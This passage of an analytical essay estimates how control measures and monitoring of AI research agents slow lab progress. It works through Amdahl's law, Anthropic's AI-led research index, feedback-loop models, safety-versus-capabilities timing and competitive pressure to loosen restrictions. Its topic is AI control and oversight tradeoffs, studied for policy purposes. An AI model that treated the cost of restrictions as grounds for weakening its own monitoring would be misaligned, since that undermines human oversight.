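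Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. If a restriction had prevented those fixes, Anthropic would have lost something useful, but probably not four years of progress on its models.

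### How much of the research AI leads

A developer needs to know a to use Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's index of AI-led research looks like the obvious source. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of that work, and did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

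Anthropic built the index from internal messages and documents, which record how people and AI share today's work. Neither percentage is therefore the *a* in Amdahl's law, which is the share of total time that AI's part of the work would have taken if people had done all of it without AI. If agents work at ten times human speed, the total speedup is 1.3 when *a* is 26% and 5.3 when *a* is 90%. Halving the agents' speed would leave 86% of the gain in the first case and 60% in the second.

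The index can also rise without any change in speed. If people let an agent write a whole evaluation instead of directing it step by step, the work moves from "collaborates" to "leads", even if it takes just as long. Similarly, a restriction that requires closer supervision could lower the index without delaying the work.

But the index probably does show the direction of change, and other evidence supports this. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, rated the choice of Anthropic's best model above the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and in 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, the test does not show that models have better judgement than researchers.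 But if agents take over more of these decisions, they will do a larger share of the work, and slowing them will delay research more.

Developers could also ask their staff how much restrictions slow them down, but the answers may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic that relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

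### Bottlenecks and feedback

Amdahl's law describes one programme with a fixed amount of work. But AI research also produces better AI, which speeds up later research, so a delay today can slow that later research too. In Cunningham and colleagues' model of this loop, human researchers, AI systems and compute together improve algorithmic efficiency, so a developer needs less training compute to reach the same capability. These gains make models more capable, and more capable models contribute more to research.

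Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The loop's strength is the product of these elasticities, adjusted because discoveries usually get harder to find. If the strength is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same, but if it is below 1, those inputs must grow for progress to keep its pace.

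Agent speed may have less effect on a research programme's progress if the agents lack the judgement that some research needs, good data runs short, or there is too little compute to test the agents' ideas. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of low-level processor code already runs at 50% efficiency, agents can at most double its efficiency. Once the code is close to that limit, restricting the agents that work on it gives up little further improvement, however fast they are.

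Cunningham and colleagues calculate from published data that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points works out at roughly 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold gain is an estimate by Anthropic's staff, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. But they also expect the return per point to be rising, and they stress that both their model and the data are uncertain.

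They do not model control measures, but their numbers can be used to illustrate the effect. Suppose restrictions permanently remove 10% of a developer's research effort, while algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If AI did not feed back into research, the developer would eventually settle a little over one month behind its unrestricted path. With feedback at 9% per point, it would settle nearly three months behind. The gap could take years to settle, and it stops growing because a developer that is behind still has easier discoveries left to make. If feedback reached the 15% threshold, the gap would never stop growing.

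This assumes that restrictions take the same share of research effort from every model. But developers often restrict more capable models more tightly, as OpenAI did with Astra. Suppose each extra index point would raise research productivity by 9%, but stricter rules reduce that gain to 6%. The strength of the loop then falls from about 0.59 to 0.39. Restrictions that tighten as models improve lower the rate of progress, so the developer falls further behind where it would be without restrictions with each generation of models.

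### Whether safety research loses as much

If control measures slowed safety research and capabilities research equally, a developer would do the same amount of safety work for each new level of capability, only later. If they slowed one more than the other, the amount would change. Suppose a new model is six months away and the safety project that should precede it takes five months. The table shows what happens when restrictions make some of the work 20% slower.

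| Work that slows down | New model ready after | Safety project done after | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Both | 7.5 months | 6.25 months | 1.25 months |
| Capabilities only | 7.5 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Safety only | 6 months | 6.25 months | None |

Safety research may well lose more, because it probably triggers more false alarms and because some of it needs the newest model, which is also the most restricted.

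Safety research may also depend more on agents than capabilities research does. In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety work used 12% of the compute in research carried out by AI, but only 6% of the compute in research overall. The share of safety compute that went to AI-driven work was therefore about twice the share of capabilities compute that did. This is thin evidence, since the figures cover a single week. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also describes the figures as compute for safety monitoring. If monitoring made up much of that compute, we can learn little about safety research from the comparison.

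Some safety problems suit agents very well. One, described by Anthropic, is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. Claude-based agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. Even if monitoring had added 20% to the whole bill, the extra $3,600 would have been small relative to the gain, and a much smaller loss than doing without the agents.

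Other safety work may slow down less. Deciding which failures matter, or whether an argument for a model's safety is sound, still depends heavily on people, so a is lower and slower agents delay the work less. A developer can also favour safety research, as OpenAI did when it moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first.

Slower safety research can make restrictions last longer. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress (described in Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Suppose a better monitor would let a developer lift most of its restrictions, and would take people twelve months to build without AI. At the speedups used in the earlier illustration, building it with AI would take four months without restrictions and five with them. The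 developer's other research would then spend an extra month under restrictions, which is a reason to exempt work on monitoring from as many of them as possible.

### How much delay a developer can accept

Few people in the field think that leading companies are free of competitors and so can treat a delay mainly as a postponed benefit. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that everyone in the race has an incentive to work at "breakneck speed" and that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, argued that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays both comments from The Verge.

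The size of the threat depends on the developer's lead and on how much slower it works than its rivals:

months until the lead disappears = lead in months / relative slowdown

Suppose a developer leads by three months, and control measures slow its agents from ten times human speed to five while its rivals continue unrestricted. If agents do 60% of the work, the programme runs 11.5% slower and the lead lasts 26 months. If they do 95%, it runs 40% slower and the lead lasts less than eight months. The pressure to loosen restrictions will therefore probably increase as agents do more of the work, which is also when more of it goes unsupervised.

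Rivals with the same restrictions would not catch up in this way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that the pace of development may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and had proposed a verifiable arrangement among several laboratories in several countries.

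By September the disagreement was mostly about who should set the pace. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg emphasized independent evaluators and advisers, who can judge whether a model is safe without setting the industry's pace. President Trump called fears about the risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

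OpenAI's position contains both sides of the dispute. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments or auditors to enforce them. But he also thinks the need to build defensive systems is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds this reasoning circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

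Hobbhahn's point depends on comparing the slower programme with a faster one. If Pachocki is right about monitoring, the alternative may be a programme that has to stop. In the illustration where agents do 60% of the work, halving their speed loses the equivalent of about six weeks of unrestricted research a year. If the restrictions prevent incidents that would stop all research for longer than that, the developer gets more research done overall and is better placed even in the race. With agents doing 95% of the work, the restrictions would have to prevent almost five months of stoppages a year, which is much harder to believe.

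Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in eWeek, adds that pacing "buys time, not safety". On that view, whether a three-month delay is acceptable depends on whether the developer uses it to improve its safeguards.

Rivals also have to believe that a slowdown is real before they match it. Hobbhahn notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether a laboratory is sincere about pausing. OpenAI's August figures could easily have misled someone who saw only those for the Astra-class models, which fell 59% in one week while the total barely moved. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. They could then check the total compute and what it was used for.
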